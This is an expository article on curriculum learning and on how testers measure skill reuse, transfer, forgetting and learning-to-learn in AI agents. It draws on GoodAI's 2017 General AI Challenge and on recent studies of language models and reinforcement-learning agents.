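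The curriculum is based on *learning progress*, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. The program keeps two running averages of the success rate, one of which reacts faster than the other. If the fast average is 12% and the slow one is 7%, the agent is improving. The program gives extra weight to progress on tasks with low success rates, and devotes about 90% of training to the 20% of tasks with the highest weighted progress.

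Kanitscheider and colleagues argue that a simpler rule, choosing tasks on which the agent succeeds about half the time, can waste training. If only 20% of games start in a jungle, an agent that has mastered collecting jungle wood will still succeed only 20% of the time. A rule based on success rates may keep selecting this task even though the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

| Training method | Items learned, out of 107 |
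|---|---|
| Random choice of tasks | 17 |
| Random choice, with a bonus for collecting any item on the list | 43 |
| Random choice, with a bonus only for items not yet learned | about 70 |
| Tasks chosen by learning progress, with the same bonus | 82 |

Most of the improvement came from the exploration bonus. Choosing tasks by progress added about 12 items. The researchers did not test the curriculum without the bonus, so the curriculum's effect alone is unknown. They show only one run per method because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they report that results varied little between runs.

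The curriculum with 82 items counted both gains and losses as progress. With a version that counted only gains, the agent reached 79 items but kept forgetting and relearning many of them. When the agent got better at collecting saplings, for example, the program sent it to the surface more often. The agent then improved at other surface tasks, so the program chose those more often too, and the agent forgot how to mine. Counting losses prevented this because the program brought back the mining tasks as soon as performance on them began to drop.

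An agent can learn to reach items that have many prerequisites without a curriculum. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer, an algorithm that uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch.

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) explain in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* that progress on a task is also an incomplete guide to its value. Practising one task can immediately improve performance on others, or make them easier to learn later. And if an agent has never succeeded at a task, its record cannot show whether it is close to succeeding or still far from it.

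Before training began, Pappalardo and colleagues therefore asked a language model which of 256 goals in the game Craftax would help with which others. They also asked which skills would show that the agent was ready for a given goal. Their program combined these judgments with measured progress. In one set of runs, only one target goal counted, and the agent could practice on the others. The table shows average success rates over five runs after about 1.5 billion steps.

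| Target goal | Progress only | Progress and the language model's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth goal, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended up about equal, but the agent learned faster with the judgments. An agent that practised only the target ended with a success rate of zero on all four goals. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the progress-only program had no information about which of the other goals were relevant and chose among them at random.

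When all 256 goals counted equally, the judgments made little difference to an ordinary agent's final result. They helped more when the agent could reuse behavior learned for one goal while pursuing another. Its average success rate was 31.3%, compared with 25.5% for progress alone. How much a good order helps therefore depends on how well the agent can reuse its skills. The experiment also suggests a partial answer to GoodAI's worry about labor, since a language model identified the prerequisites.

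Developers now use similar methods to train language models. Some methods give a model several attempts at each problem and reinforce the better ones, so a problem the model always or never solves leaves no better attempts to reinforce. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes a method that favors problems with the most varied results, which for pass-or-fail problems means a success rate of 50%. *PAC* (2026) adds a check on whether recent training on a type of task has raised the model's rewards. It reached higher average scores than random sampling and a method without this check. This fits the jungle example, where a middling success rate did not mean there was anything left to learn.

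### Does the order matter?

The Minecraft and Craftax experiments changed both how often and when the agent practised each task. To test whether order matters by itself, researchers have to keep the training material the same and change only its sequence.

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) compared training on easy problems first with training in random order. They used six language models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, and arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly, for example by the number of reasoning steps. Both groups of models trained on the same range of problems for the same amount of training. The researchers then tested them on harder problems than any they had trained on.

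Mordig and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any of the orders they tried, including hard-to-easy. For one type of arithmetic, the models trained on problems with one to five steps. Before this training, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters solved 3% of the problems with 11 or more steps. It solved 27% after training in random order and 28% after starting with the easy ones. On another type of problem, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 0% to 53% with random order and to 52% with easy problems first.

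This is evidence that order is unimportant, but easy tasks can still be useful, since the model became much better at long problems after practising only short ones. The models had also learned a lot from their original training, and the Llama model could solve 95% of the one-step problems before the experiment. According to the paper, order might still affect how quickly a model learns, even if it does not change the final result.

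*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) reports a different result for mathematical reasoning. The researchers ranked problems by five kinds of difficulty, including how uncertain the model was, and trained three models on them from easy to hard and from hard to easy. With the same data and amount of training, changing the order could substantially change the results. The two studies used different models, problems and measures of difficulty, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that "easy first" is not a reliable rule.

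Order also has mixed effects in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters on the same text, sorted by the typical age at which people learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. Sorting by the variety of verbs improved performance on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency made performance on certain quantifiers about 14 points worse. Sorting also made training more stable, mainly in the smaller models. Elgaar and Amiri caution that sorting changed when the models saw code, scientific abstracts and web pages, so the effects may not be due to difficulty.

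Two other studies are more favorable to curricula. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data a model had seen in a successful curriculum, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. This model did better than one trained on randomly ordered data from the full set, so leaving out the most difficult texts had helped. The model trained on the same data in curriculum order did better still. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) orders examples by their measured influence on training instead of by human judgments of difficulty. This improved results by up to 12.4 percentage points for one type of model and 4.6 for another. The paper suggests that the gains may come from the dynamics of training rather than from any resemblance to how children develop.

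Differences in how often the learner gets useful feedback may explain why the results differ. An agent rewarded only for placing a furnace learns nothing until it succeeds, which may never happen without practice on simpler goals. A language model in pretraining gets feedback on every word it predicts, so it can learn something from a difficult text even at the start. If this explanation is right, order should matter most for agents with rare rewards and few initial skills, which are the conditions GoodAI and Facebook chose for their tests.

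### Large models without a skill curriculum

Rosa and Feyereisl wrote in 2016 that learning all the skills of a general AI at once was infeasible. Large language models have since learned to translate, program and do mathematics, mostly from huge collections of text that nobody had arranged by skill. Developers evidently do not need to list such skills in advance and teach them one by one, which weakens the case for teaching with hand-built curricula. The case for testing with them is less affected, because a model can acquire many skills without using one to learn another.

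Defenders of curricula can reply that developers do train these models in a deliberate order. As Elgaar and Amiri note, Meta changed the mixture of texts during the pretraining of Llama 3. The developers of OLMo 2 followed a long first stage with a shorter one that contained more high-quality text, and Olmo 3 adds a stage for long documents. Reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, often comes later and can have its own order. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes methods that move from easy to hard problems. In another method, the model starts near the end of a worked solution and has to complete more and more of it. A third first rewards the model for each test its program passes, and later only if the whole program is correct.

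The reply is right that order still plays a part in training, but the stages of pretraining are much coarser than the curricula GoodAI and Facebook had in mind. The stages order kinds of text, each of which may teach hundreds of skills, and do not specify which skills should help with which others. A stage with better text might improve a model's algebra and translation at the same time, without either skill helping the model learn the other.

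## Testing whether earlier skills are reused

A well-ordered curriculum gives an agent the chance to reuse what it has learned, and the tester then has to find out whether it did. GoodAI's test compares how many steps a baseline agent and an agent that has already learned tasks 1 and 2 need to pass task 3. Feyereisl and colleagues write the condition for gradual learning as

ρ(α<sub>1,2</sub>, T<sub>3</sub>) < ρ(α, T<sub>3</sub>)

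Here α is the baseline agent, α<sub>1,2</sub> is the same agent after tasks 1 and 2, and ρ is the number of steps an agent takes to pass task 3, including steps on failed instances.

For the string-checking agent, tasks 1 to 3 could be the one-pattern, "or" and "and" tasks from CommAI-mini. Suppose the baseline agent needs 10,000 steps to pass task 3, and the trained agent needs 4,000 after training for 7,000 steps on tasks 1 and 2. The trained agent passes the test because it needed 6,000 fewer steps on task 3.

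Feyereisl and colleagues concede that passing does not ensure that gradual learning has occurred. They define gradual learning as reusing earlier knowledge to learn more efficiently without forgetting, whereas the inequality only compares two step counts. The agent may have saved the 6,000 steps just by getting used to the stream of bytes and rewards, or by luck. It could even have forgotten task 1. They therefore treat a pass as evidence only that the agent does better on later tasks after solving earlier ones.

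The test also sets no minimum saving, so an agent that needed 9,999 steps would pass. An agent that learns task 3 in 500 steps with or without earlier training would fail, even though it learns much faster than ours.

### Measuring the benefit in steps and scores

*Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) describes several measures of transfer, all of which compare an agent that trained on other tasks first with one that trained only on the target task. The table applies five of these measures to our example, using made-up scores and assuming that an agent passes task 3 once it gets about 95% of the answers right.

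| Measure | What the tester measures | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw performance transfer | The score on task 3 right after tasks 1 and 2 | 65%, compared with 50% for guessing |
| Gain | The score after 4,000 steps on task 3, with and without the earlier training | 95% and 70%, a gain of 25 points |
| Fixed-budget comparison | The score on task 3 after 10,000 steps in total | The baseline agent has passed, but the trained agent has not |
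| Training-time transfer | The number of steps saved on task 3 | 10,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 |
| Composite time | The steps on task 3 plus those on the earlier tasks | 4,000 + 7,000 = 11,000 |

The composite time is 1,000 steps longer than the baseline agent's training, so training directly on task 3 is faster for a developer who only needs an agent for that task. But if the developer needs all three skills, training one agent for 11,000 steps is better than training one for 7,000 and another for 10,000. The earlier training also saves time overall if a fourth task benefits as much as the third, because the total is then 15,000 steps instead of 20,000.

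Bieger and colleagues suggest composite measures for teachers deciding whether to split a task into parts. Feyereisl and colleagues write that once an agent has a skill, the time it took to discover that skill no longer matters. This is reasonable if the agent has many tasks ahead of it, but a tester who ignores the 7,000 steps can make any curriculum look efficient by moving more of the work into the earlier tasks.

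Bieger and colleagues also propose measuring how much new knowledge an agent has to add before it reaches a given score. This can differ from the time it takes, because many learning algorithms go over the same data repeatedly. Time is easier to measure, though, because we can count steps but have no simple way to measure the amount of knowledge in a neural network.

### Forward and backward transfer

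Researchers in continual learning, where a system learns one task after another, usually measure scores instead of steps. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the system on every task after each stage of training and put the results in a matrix. The entry R<sub>i,j</sub> is the score on task j after training on task i. Our agent's matrix might look like this:

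| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After task 1 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| After task 2 | 85% | 95% | 65% |
| After task 3 | 80% | 90% | 95% |

With T tasks, and b<sub>i</sub> for the score on task i before any training, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define three measures:

- Average accuracy: ACC = (1/T) Σ R<sub>T,i</sub>, summed over all tasks
- Backward transfer: BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ (R<sub>T,i</sub> − R<sub>i,i</sub>), summed over all tasks except the last
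- Forward transfer: FWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ (R<sub>i−1,i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>), summed over all tasks except the first

The agent's average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, 88.3%. Its score on task 1 fell from 95% to 80% and its score on task 2 from 95% to 90%, so backward transfer, the average change, is −10 points. A negative value means the agent has forgotten something, while a positive one means later tasks improved its performance on earlier ones. Just before the agent started training on tasks 2 and 3, it scored 10 and 15 points above guessing on them, so forward transfer is the average, 12.5 points.

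This version of forward transfer measures only what the agent can do before it practices the new task, so it does not count the 6,000 steps the agent saved. If task 3 required "yes" and "no" instead of "true" and "false", the agent would get nothing right at first and would show no forward transfer. It might still learn the new words quickly and finish in a little over 4,000 steps. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often to measure learning speed, which turns each column of the matrix into a learning curve.

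Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, instead use "forward transfer" to mean how much earlier experience helps a model learn a new task from a fixed number of examples. This is closer to GoodAI's idea. The two measures can give conflicting results, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

Neither measure can detect transfer if the model has no room to improve on the new task. Meng and colleagues therefore first check how much a model improves when it gets ten times as many examples of that task. On a widely used set of 15 language tasks, the extra examples raised a small model's accuracy by only about 2 points on average, so a tester would find almost no transfer there, however good the model was at reusing skills.

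Other tasks leave more room for improvement. On one numerical reasoning task, accuracy rose from 39.7% with 10 examples to 58.8% with 500. When Meng and colleagues added selected data from earlier tasks to the 10 training examples, accuracy rose by 6.6 points, about as much as it did with 10 more examples of the task itself. The benefit shrank as the model got more examples of the new task. Testers should therefore compare agents at the same number of examples, and preferably at several.

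### Controls for other explanations

To find out how much of the saving comes from the content of tasks 1 and 2, the tester can give another copy of the agent 7,000 steps of unrelated training. For example, the copy could learn an arbitrary "true" or "false" for each of many strings, which requires the same kind of answers but no pattern checking. Suppose this copy then needs 8,500 steps for task 3. Unrelated training would account for 1,500 of the 6,000 steps saved, and the content of tasks 1 and 2 for the other 4,500.

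Unrelated training can greatly speed up later learning. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026), an image classifier first learned random labels for a set of images, then new random labels. The old labels contained no information about the new ones. Yet after a warm-up of about five passes through the data, each further pass with the old labels saved about one pass with the new ones. For some lengths of training, practicing on images made of random pixels was more efficient than practicing on the later task. Without this control, a tester might have credited the network with a reusable skill for recognizing images.

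The result depends on which unrelated tasks the tester chooses. If the tasks use letters, the copy also learns to read letters, so the benefit of reading is part of the 1,500 steps; if they use random bytes, that benefit is part of the 4,500. Unrelated training can also do harm. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, training on data from C-STANCE, a test of whether a text is for or against something, helped with only one of seven other tasks and clearly hurt five. If unrelated training slowed our agent to 11,000 steps, the content of tasks 1 and 2 would be worth 7,000 steps, more than the total saving.

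Training runs of equal length can still differ in how often the agent earns a reward, which might itself affect later learning. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) gives two copies of a model the same rewards in the same order, but the rewards depend on only one copy's answers. This tests whether control over the rewards speeds up later learning when the number of rewards is the same.

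With more copies, the tester can also examine each earlier task separately. In the following table, all copies except the first have had 7,000 steps of earlier training.

| Training before task 3 | Steps needed for task 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| Unrelated tasks | 8,500 |
| Task 1, then unrelated tasks | 6,500 |
| Task 2, then task 1 | 5,000 |
| Task 1, then task 2 | 4,000 |

The agent needs 2,500 more steps when unrelated training replaces task 2, so task 2 contributed something that task 1 did not. If the agent had still needed only 4,000 steps, task 2 would not have been a real prerequisite, even if the curriculum's designers believed it was. Reversing the order adds 1,000 steps. This may be because task 1 helps with task 2, as the designers intended, or because the agent benefits more from whatever it learned last.

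The second explanation is plausible, given the results in *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where agents had to discover hidden rules. Agents learned a combination of two rules, A and B, fastest when they had just learned both. They were slower after learning only one of the two and an unrelated rule, and slowest after two unrelated rules. But when they learned an unrelated rule after both A and B, much of the benefit disappeared. For one combined rule, learning an unrelated rule and then one of the two parts helped almost as much as learning both parts. A small saving may therefore mean that the agent has forgotten a useful skill, not that it can't reuse one.

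*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes a similar removal experiment with a language model. The researchers left out 8 elementary skills, a third of the total, and excluded every combination containing them from reinforcement learning. Accuracy on those combinations fell. Putting the skills back on their own did not help much with longer combinations, but putting back examples that combined them did. The model needed practice in combining its skills as well as the skills themselves, so a tester who removes a prerequisite should avoid removing this practice too.

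The tester should also compare the agents after the same total number of training steps, in case the trained agent is ahead only because it has had more practice. In our example, this comparison favors the baseline agent, which has already passed task 3 after 10,000 steps. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends giving agents the same sequence of tasks and the same amount of storage. Otherwise, an agent that can keep thousands of old examples has an advantage over one that can't.

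Repeated runs are necessary because step counts vary a lot by chance. Under the General AI Challenge's pass rule, the agent that is right 80% of the time and learns nothing along the way needs six instances on average, with a standard deviation of about four. If the tester runs each copy only once and the earlier training makes no difference, the trained agent will still need fewer steps, and so pass GoodAI's test, nearly half the time. If it is faster in ten out of ten pairs of runs, luck is an unlikely explanation, because the chance of that result when earlier training makes no difference is less than 1 in 1,000.

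Finally, testers can check whether an agent has memorized solutions by giving it new combinations of skills it already knows. They could teach our agent "or" and "not" separately, then give it descriptions that contain both. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares two ways of preparing a small Llama model for such a test. After supervised training on combined problems, the model solved 10.5% of the new combinations. When it learned the elementary skills first, then practiced combining them through reinforcement learning, it solved 36.9%. The two versions differed in training method as well as earlier skills, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the skills. Testers should also keep the combinations secret, as GoodAI did with its evaluation tasks.

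### The test for forgetting

GoodAI also requires that an agent keep its old skills. After the agent has learned task 3, the tester gives it task 2 again and counts the steps it needs to pass. The agent avoids catastrophic forgetting if

ρ(α<sub>1,2,3</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>) ≤ c · ρ(α<sub>1,2</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>)

The right-hand side contains the number of steps the agent needed, before learning task 3, to pass task 2 again. The constant c is the largest slowdown the tester permits. Suppose the agent needed 500 steps before learning task 3 and 1,500 after it. It fails if c is 2 and passes if c is 4.

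Feyereisl and colleagues describe c only as "some constant of the agent" and give no value. Without a value, the test has no definite outcome, because for any result there is some c that lets the agent pass. If each agent has its own c, the test can't be used to compare agents either. Testers therefore have to fix c before seeing any results and use the same value for every agent.

Researchers should also choose c with the original training time in mind. If our agent first learned task 2 in 4,000 steps and c is 10, it could take 5,000 steps to pass the task again, longer than it took the first time, and still count as not having forgotten it. A sensible rule would also cap the time allowed, for example at half the original training time.

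GoodAI's test measures *relearning*, or how quickly an agent regains a skill, while backward transfer measures *retention*, or how well the agent performs the skill before practicing it again. An agent that fails at task 2 immediately after task 3 but recovers within a few hundred steps does badly on retention and well on relearning.

Whether researchers measure retention or relearning speed can change which method looks best. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) trained small networks to recognize two kinds of handwritten digits, then two others, then the first two again. They compared four optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Networks trained with RMSProp retained far more than the others, but those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler method, relearned fastest. With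 pictures of clothing, the networks got almost nothing right on the first two classes after learning the others, whichever optimizer they used. A retention test would have shown no difference between the optimizers, although relearning speed still differed. Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting both measures in experiments of this kind.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) applies a relearning test to robots. Pi0, a large model already trained on images, text and robot data, learned simulated tasks from demonstrations. After it learned a further task, the researchers took the part that processes images and language and retrained the model on the previous task. Pi0 regained its earlier peak performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, depending on the set of tasks. A small model without pretraining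 needed 33% to 187% of its original steps.

These percentages compare each model with its own first attempt, so they don't just reflect that Pi0 learns quickly. But the later task may have taught Pi0 something about the simulated robot that would help with any task in the set. To check this, the researchers would have to see whether Pi0 learns a new task from the same set equally quickly. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) raises another concern, that the pretraining data of such models often include the standard test tasks. The model may then be reactivating skills it memorized before the experiment began.

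### Retaining a skill without reusing it

An agent can do well on a forgetting test without reusing anything, for example by storing a separate solution for each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tried this on 20 tasks that involved recognizing digits rotated by different angles. After one pass through the data, 20 separate networks had forgotten nothing, but their average accuracy was only 56%. A single network that stored some old examples and avoided updates that would make it worse on them reached 86%, with a backward transfer of +5 points. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since each of the separate networks was much smaller.

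In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) separate reuse from retention more directly. Their agents learned five tasks in a simple grid world, then went through all five again in new layouts. Each task added a requirement, in this order: reaching the right object, picking one up, opening a locked door with a key, moving obstacles aside, and finding a hidden key in a maze.

One method, Scratch-Reuse, trains a new policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) for each task, stores it, and uses it again only when the same task returns. It can therefore retain a skill but cannot apply it to a different task. Lillo and Cheney's own method, TeLAPA, stores around 250 varied policies per task. When a task begins, it tries out a selection of policies from all earlier tasks and continues training from a promising one. A third method, L2Init, trains a single policy but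 discourages large changes from its starting weights.

The target on each task was 90% of the average best success rate of agents trained from scratch. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Method | Average success rate | Tasks on which the agent reached the target in the first round | Backward transfer | Steps to reach the target in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch-Reuse | 53% | 30% | −5 points | 5.5 million |
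| L2Init | 18% | 11% | −13 points | 9.5 million |
| TeLAPA | 71% | 50% | −30 points | 3.4 million |

TeLAPA would rank last of the three on backward transfer alone, even though it learned the most tasks and recovered fastest on average when they returned. L2Init forgot less mainly because it had learned so little. Similarly, in the robot experiments with Pi0, a version trained from scratch showed no forgetting on average but succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 86% for the fully pretrained version.

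TeLAPA clearly has a higher success rate, but its advantage in speed is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals for the second round overlap (1.3 to 5.4 million steps for TeLAPA and 3.2 to 7.8 million for Scratch-Reuse). TeLAPA also took about 30% more time to run than continuing to train one policy. None of the compared methods trained on unrelated tasks first, so some of the benefit may come from general familiarity with the grid world.

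Lillo and Cheney also looked at which stored policies were most useful for other tasks. In 35.5% of the task pairs they examined, a policy that was only good enough on the old task was a better starting point for the new one than the policy that was best on the old task. Testers who keep only the highest-scoring version of an agent may therefore underestimate how much its earlier training can help.

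### When to look inside the agent

Behavioral tests can show that an agent benefits from earlier tasks, but they often can't show which part of its earlier learning it reuses. The agent's internal states can sometimes help. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught about 300 people and the same number of small neural networks where six plants grow on a ring-shaped planet in summer and winter. In task A, the angle from the summer location to the winter location was the same for every plant, such as 120° clockwise. Task B had new plants, and the angle was either the same as in task A, 30° different or 180° different. The learners then returned to task A.

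When the angle changed by 30°, the networks started task B with the old rule and learned quickly, but then applied the new rule to the old plants. When it changed by 180°, they learned task B more slowly but could still do task A. The networks' internal activity explained the difference. With a 30° change, the activity patterns for both tasks lay in the same plane, so the networks had reused what they had built for task A. With a 180° change, the two planes were at right angles because the networks had built something new. Both groups had learned both tasks almost perfectly by the end of training, so their final training scores would not have shown which networks had reused earlier learning.

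Networks trained on the same tasks can also differ in this way. For the 30° change, Holton and colleagues trained one group of networks with small initial weights and another with larger ones.

| | Small initial weights | Larger initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the planes for tasks A and B | 0.5° | 75° |
| Drop in accuracy at the start of task B, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
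| Probability of using rule B on returning to task A | about 100% | 20% |

The networks that reused more also forgot more. People showed the same pattern. Of those who had learned task B after a 30° change, just under half used rule B when they returned to task A, and these people had also adapted to task B more easily. An agent that does very well on GoodAI's test of gradual learning may therefore do badly on the company's test for forgetting, which is a good reason to require both.

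But similar internal activity does not by itself prove reuse. Ashley and colleagues tested a measure of how much a network's activity overlaps for different inputs, which other researchers had proposed as a sign of forgetting. This measure often ranked optimizers differently from other measures, and they advise against relying on it alone.

Changing the agent's internals gives stronger evidence than observing them. If our agent reuses its pattern checker in task 3, then disabling the checker should make task 3 harder to learn, while disabling an unrelated part of similar size should matter less. Researchers testing Pi0 did something similar to locate forgetting. They combined the image and language part from after training on a later task with an older version of the part that controls movement, and also tried the reverse. Performance on the old task fell more when the image and language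 part was the newer one. This may not mean that the part had lost its knowledge, because two parts trained at different times may no longer work well together.

Such experiments are easier when an agent stores its skills separately, as some agents built on language models do, because the tester can delete a single skill and repeat the task. To compare very different systems, Bieger and colleagues generally prefer tests that use only inputs and outputs. A person and a neural network can both learn where plants grow in winter, but a tester can measure the angle between two planes of activity only in the network.

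## Testing whether an agent learns to learn

GoodAI's reuse test covers one later task at a time. An agent that learns to learn should need less and less practice as it meets new tasks, so a tester has to track its progress over a series of tasks.

Feyereisl and colleagues distinguish three levels of learning, which a guessing game can illustrate. The environment secretly chooses a letter and rewards the agent each time the agent sends that letter. At the first level, the agent solves a single instance of the game. If the letter is Q, the agent tries one character after another until it gets a reward, and then keeps sending Q.

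At the second level, the agent finds a strategy that works across instances. In the next instance the letter is F, so remembering Q doesn't help. But if the environment always chooses from the same four letters, the agent can learn, after enough instances, to try only those four and stay with the one that earns a reward. It then finds the letter in 2.5 attempts on average, while an agent that tries all 256 possible bytes in random order needs 128.5.

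At the third level, the agent adapts faster to a new task. Suppose the environment now shows one of the four letters at a time, and each letter has its own secret answer from the same set. An agent that applies its old strategy to each letter separately will find all four answers in about 10 attempts, while one that starts over and searches through all possible bytes will need about 514.

### Why one-shot learning is a narrower ability

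Baroni and colleagues call one-shot learning challenging but more limited than learning to learn. An image classifier that learns a new kind of animal from one picture already knows that its input is a picture and its answer should be a name. Its developers may have designed the whole learning procedure around those facts, which would not help it plan a delivery route. Baroni and colleagues want a machine that can help with a scientific problem in the morning and stock the fridge at night. They expect such a machine to store solutions to parts of problems and recombine them in new tasks.

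In Feyereisl and colleagues' scheme, one-shot learning belongs to the second level because the agent uses what the instances of a task have in common. The boundary between the second and third levels depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. Baroni and colleagues note that all the CommAI-mini recognition tasks could be regarded as a single task. An agent that moves from "or" to "and" would then only be generalizing within that task. Testers should therefore say what counts as a new task before they claim that an agent has learned to learn.

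### What the test needs

The test needs a continuous flow of new tasks, and the tester has to record how much data the agent uses on each. The tasks also have to be related, since an agent can't recombine its earlier solutions if the later tasks have nothing in common with the earlier ones.

Baroni and colleagues also reject the usual split between training and testing. In some game-playing contests, the organizers let an agent practice on one set of levels for a limited time, then test it on levels it has never seen. This measures what the agent can do after practice, but not how quickly it learns something new, because the learning is over when the test begins. Without the split, every answer is both a test and an opportunity to learn, and the mistakes an agent makes while learning count against it.

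The result is a learning curve across tasks. One agent's curve is hard to interpret on its own because the tasks may get harder or easier. The following made-up figures show why the tester should also give each task to a new copy of the agent.

| Task | Steps needed by the experienced agent | Steps needed by a new copy | Experienced agent's steps as a share of the new copy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
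| 2 | 7,000 | 14,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 6,000 | 20,000 | 30% |
| 4 | 6,000 | 40,000 | 15% |

The experienced agent was still getting better at learning after task 3, even though its own step count stopped falling, because task 4 was twice as hard for a new copy. Baroni and colleagues want rewards to become rarer over time, as they do for people growing up, so the tester should also make sure that both copies get rewards equally often.

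The share may still fall either because the agent has found a better way to learn or just because it has collected more skills that happen to be useful. To tell which, the tester can add a task that requires the same way of learning but none of the earlier content, such as the guessing game with numbers instead of letters.

### One curriculum is a single sample

A tester checks whether an agent has mastered a task by drawing instances from it. Feyereisl and colleagues apply the same reasoning to curricula. They imagine a distribution of possible curricula and say the training and evaluation curricula should be drawn from it separately. On this view, all the public tasks of the General AI Challenge together count as one sample.

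Adding tasks to a curriculum doesn't solve the problem if the tasks all share the same conventions. In the CommAI-mini tasks, for example, every question ends with a period. An agent could learn to start answering when it sees a period, which would help with all of these tasks but fail in a curriculum that marks the end of a question differently. Feyereisl and colleagues concede that one curriculum may be too little to learn from and that participants might have to write their own.

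Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, found a similar problem in question answering. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. It scored 86.5 out of 100 on new SQuAD questions but only 35.6 on TriviaQA, whose questions were written by trivia enthusiasts and are also answered from a text. They conclude that learning a dataset is very different from learning a task.

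The tester's own result is also uncertain if there is only one evaluation curriculum. An agent that can complete half of all comparable curricula has an even chance of failing the one the tester picked.

### The General AI Challenge of 2017

GoodAI launched its challenge in February 2017 and gave participants six months to develop an agent. In *First round of General AI Challenge just launched* (Rosa, 2017), the company's founder, Marek Rosa, announced $50,000 in prizes for this round and $5 million for the whole series. Of the $50,000, GoodAI reserved $30,000 for the three agents that completed the evaluation curriculum in the fewest steps and $20,000 for the most promising ideas, with or without a working agent.

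At each step, the environment sent the agent one byte and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and the agent sent one byte back. Rosa explains that GoodAI chose a text-like environment because it is easier to see why one task builds on another there than in a video game. José Hernández-Orallo, an adviser to the challenge, wrote in *A blogpost about how the General AI Challenge is different from other AI challenges* (2017) that he was pleased participants would not have to deal with vision.

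The environment did not signal a change of instance or task, so agents had to infer it from their errors. If an agent is right 95% of the time, the chance of three errors in a row is only 1 in 8,000, so the rule has probably changed. For an agent that is still right only half the time, the chance is 1 in 8, so three errors in a row are weak evidence of a change. Agents also could not return to an earlier task for more practice.

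GoodAI tested the agents on a secret curriculum, which it made by modifying and extending the public one. It also added a *scrambler*, which replaces familiar symbols with unfamiliar ones. For example, every "true" might become "k7#q", so that neither a person's knowledge of English nor the words developers built into a program would help. If each symbol always has the same replacement, scrambling should make no difference to an agent that starts without assumptions about symbols. The gap between an agent's scores with and without the scrambler therefore measures how much the agent relies on such assumptions. GoodAI ran the agents both ways and reports that the scrambler made the evaluation significantly more difficult.

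Each agent had 24 hours to complete the curriculum on hardware chosen by GoodAI. More than 500 people from 56 countries registered, according to *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017), but GoodAI received only 13 submissions, eight of which included an agent. None of the eight agents completed the curriculum. The best completed almost 25% of the tasks, and some spent all 24 hours on the first task.

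GoodAI therefore did not award the prizes for agents. For the ideas prize, part of its team read the papers without knowing how well the agents had done, and GoodAI shortlisted six submissions. The jury, which included Tomas Mikolov of Facebook, found the four best submissions too similar in quality to pick a winner and thought all of them needed more work. Dan Barry, Andrés del Campo Novales, Andreas Ipp and Susumu Katayama shared the $7,000 second prize. Ipp had the most points and also received a graphics card.

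The organizers drew several lessons for future rounds, besides giving agents more time on each instance:

- A leaderboard with automatic scoring might keep participants motivated.
- Only agents that reach a certain task within a set time should get the full 24 hours.
- The interface should use only printable ASCII characters, because the 256 possible values had caused unnecessary technical difficulties.
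- GoodAI should consider testing people on the scrambled tasks.
- Future programming rounds should have no prize for ideas, since the jury had found it hard to judge proposals from limited information.

GoodAI promised another gradual learning round for 2018, but it does not appear to have taken place. The second round was instead "Solving the AI Race", which ran from January to May 2018. According to *Round results*, GoodAI asked for policies and other ways of dealing with the risks of a race to develop AI. GoodAI's later summary, *General AI Challenge*, lists only two rounds. In its review of 2019, GoodAI (2020) planned a third round about Badger, its new design for an agent made up of many cooperating parts. It also offered grants for Badger research.

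### What the failure shows

The agents may have been too weak. Baroni and colleagues had predicted that existing methods could not solve even the CommAI-mini tasks without an astronomical number of examples. The participants also had limited resources. Del Campo Novales, for example, discovered the challenge two months before the deadline and worked on his agent for almost 150 hours in his spare time.

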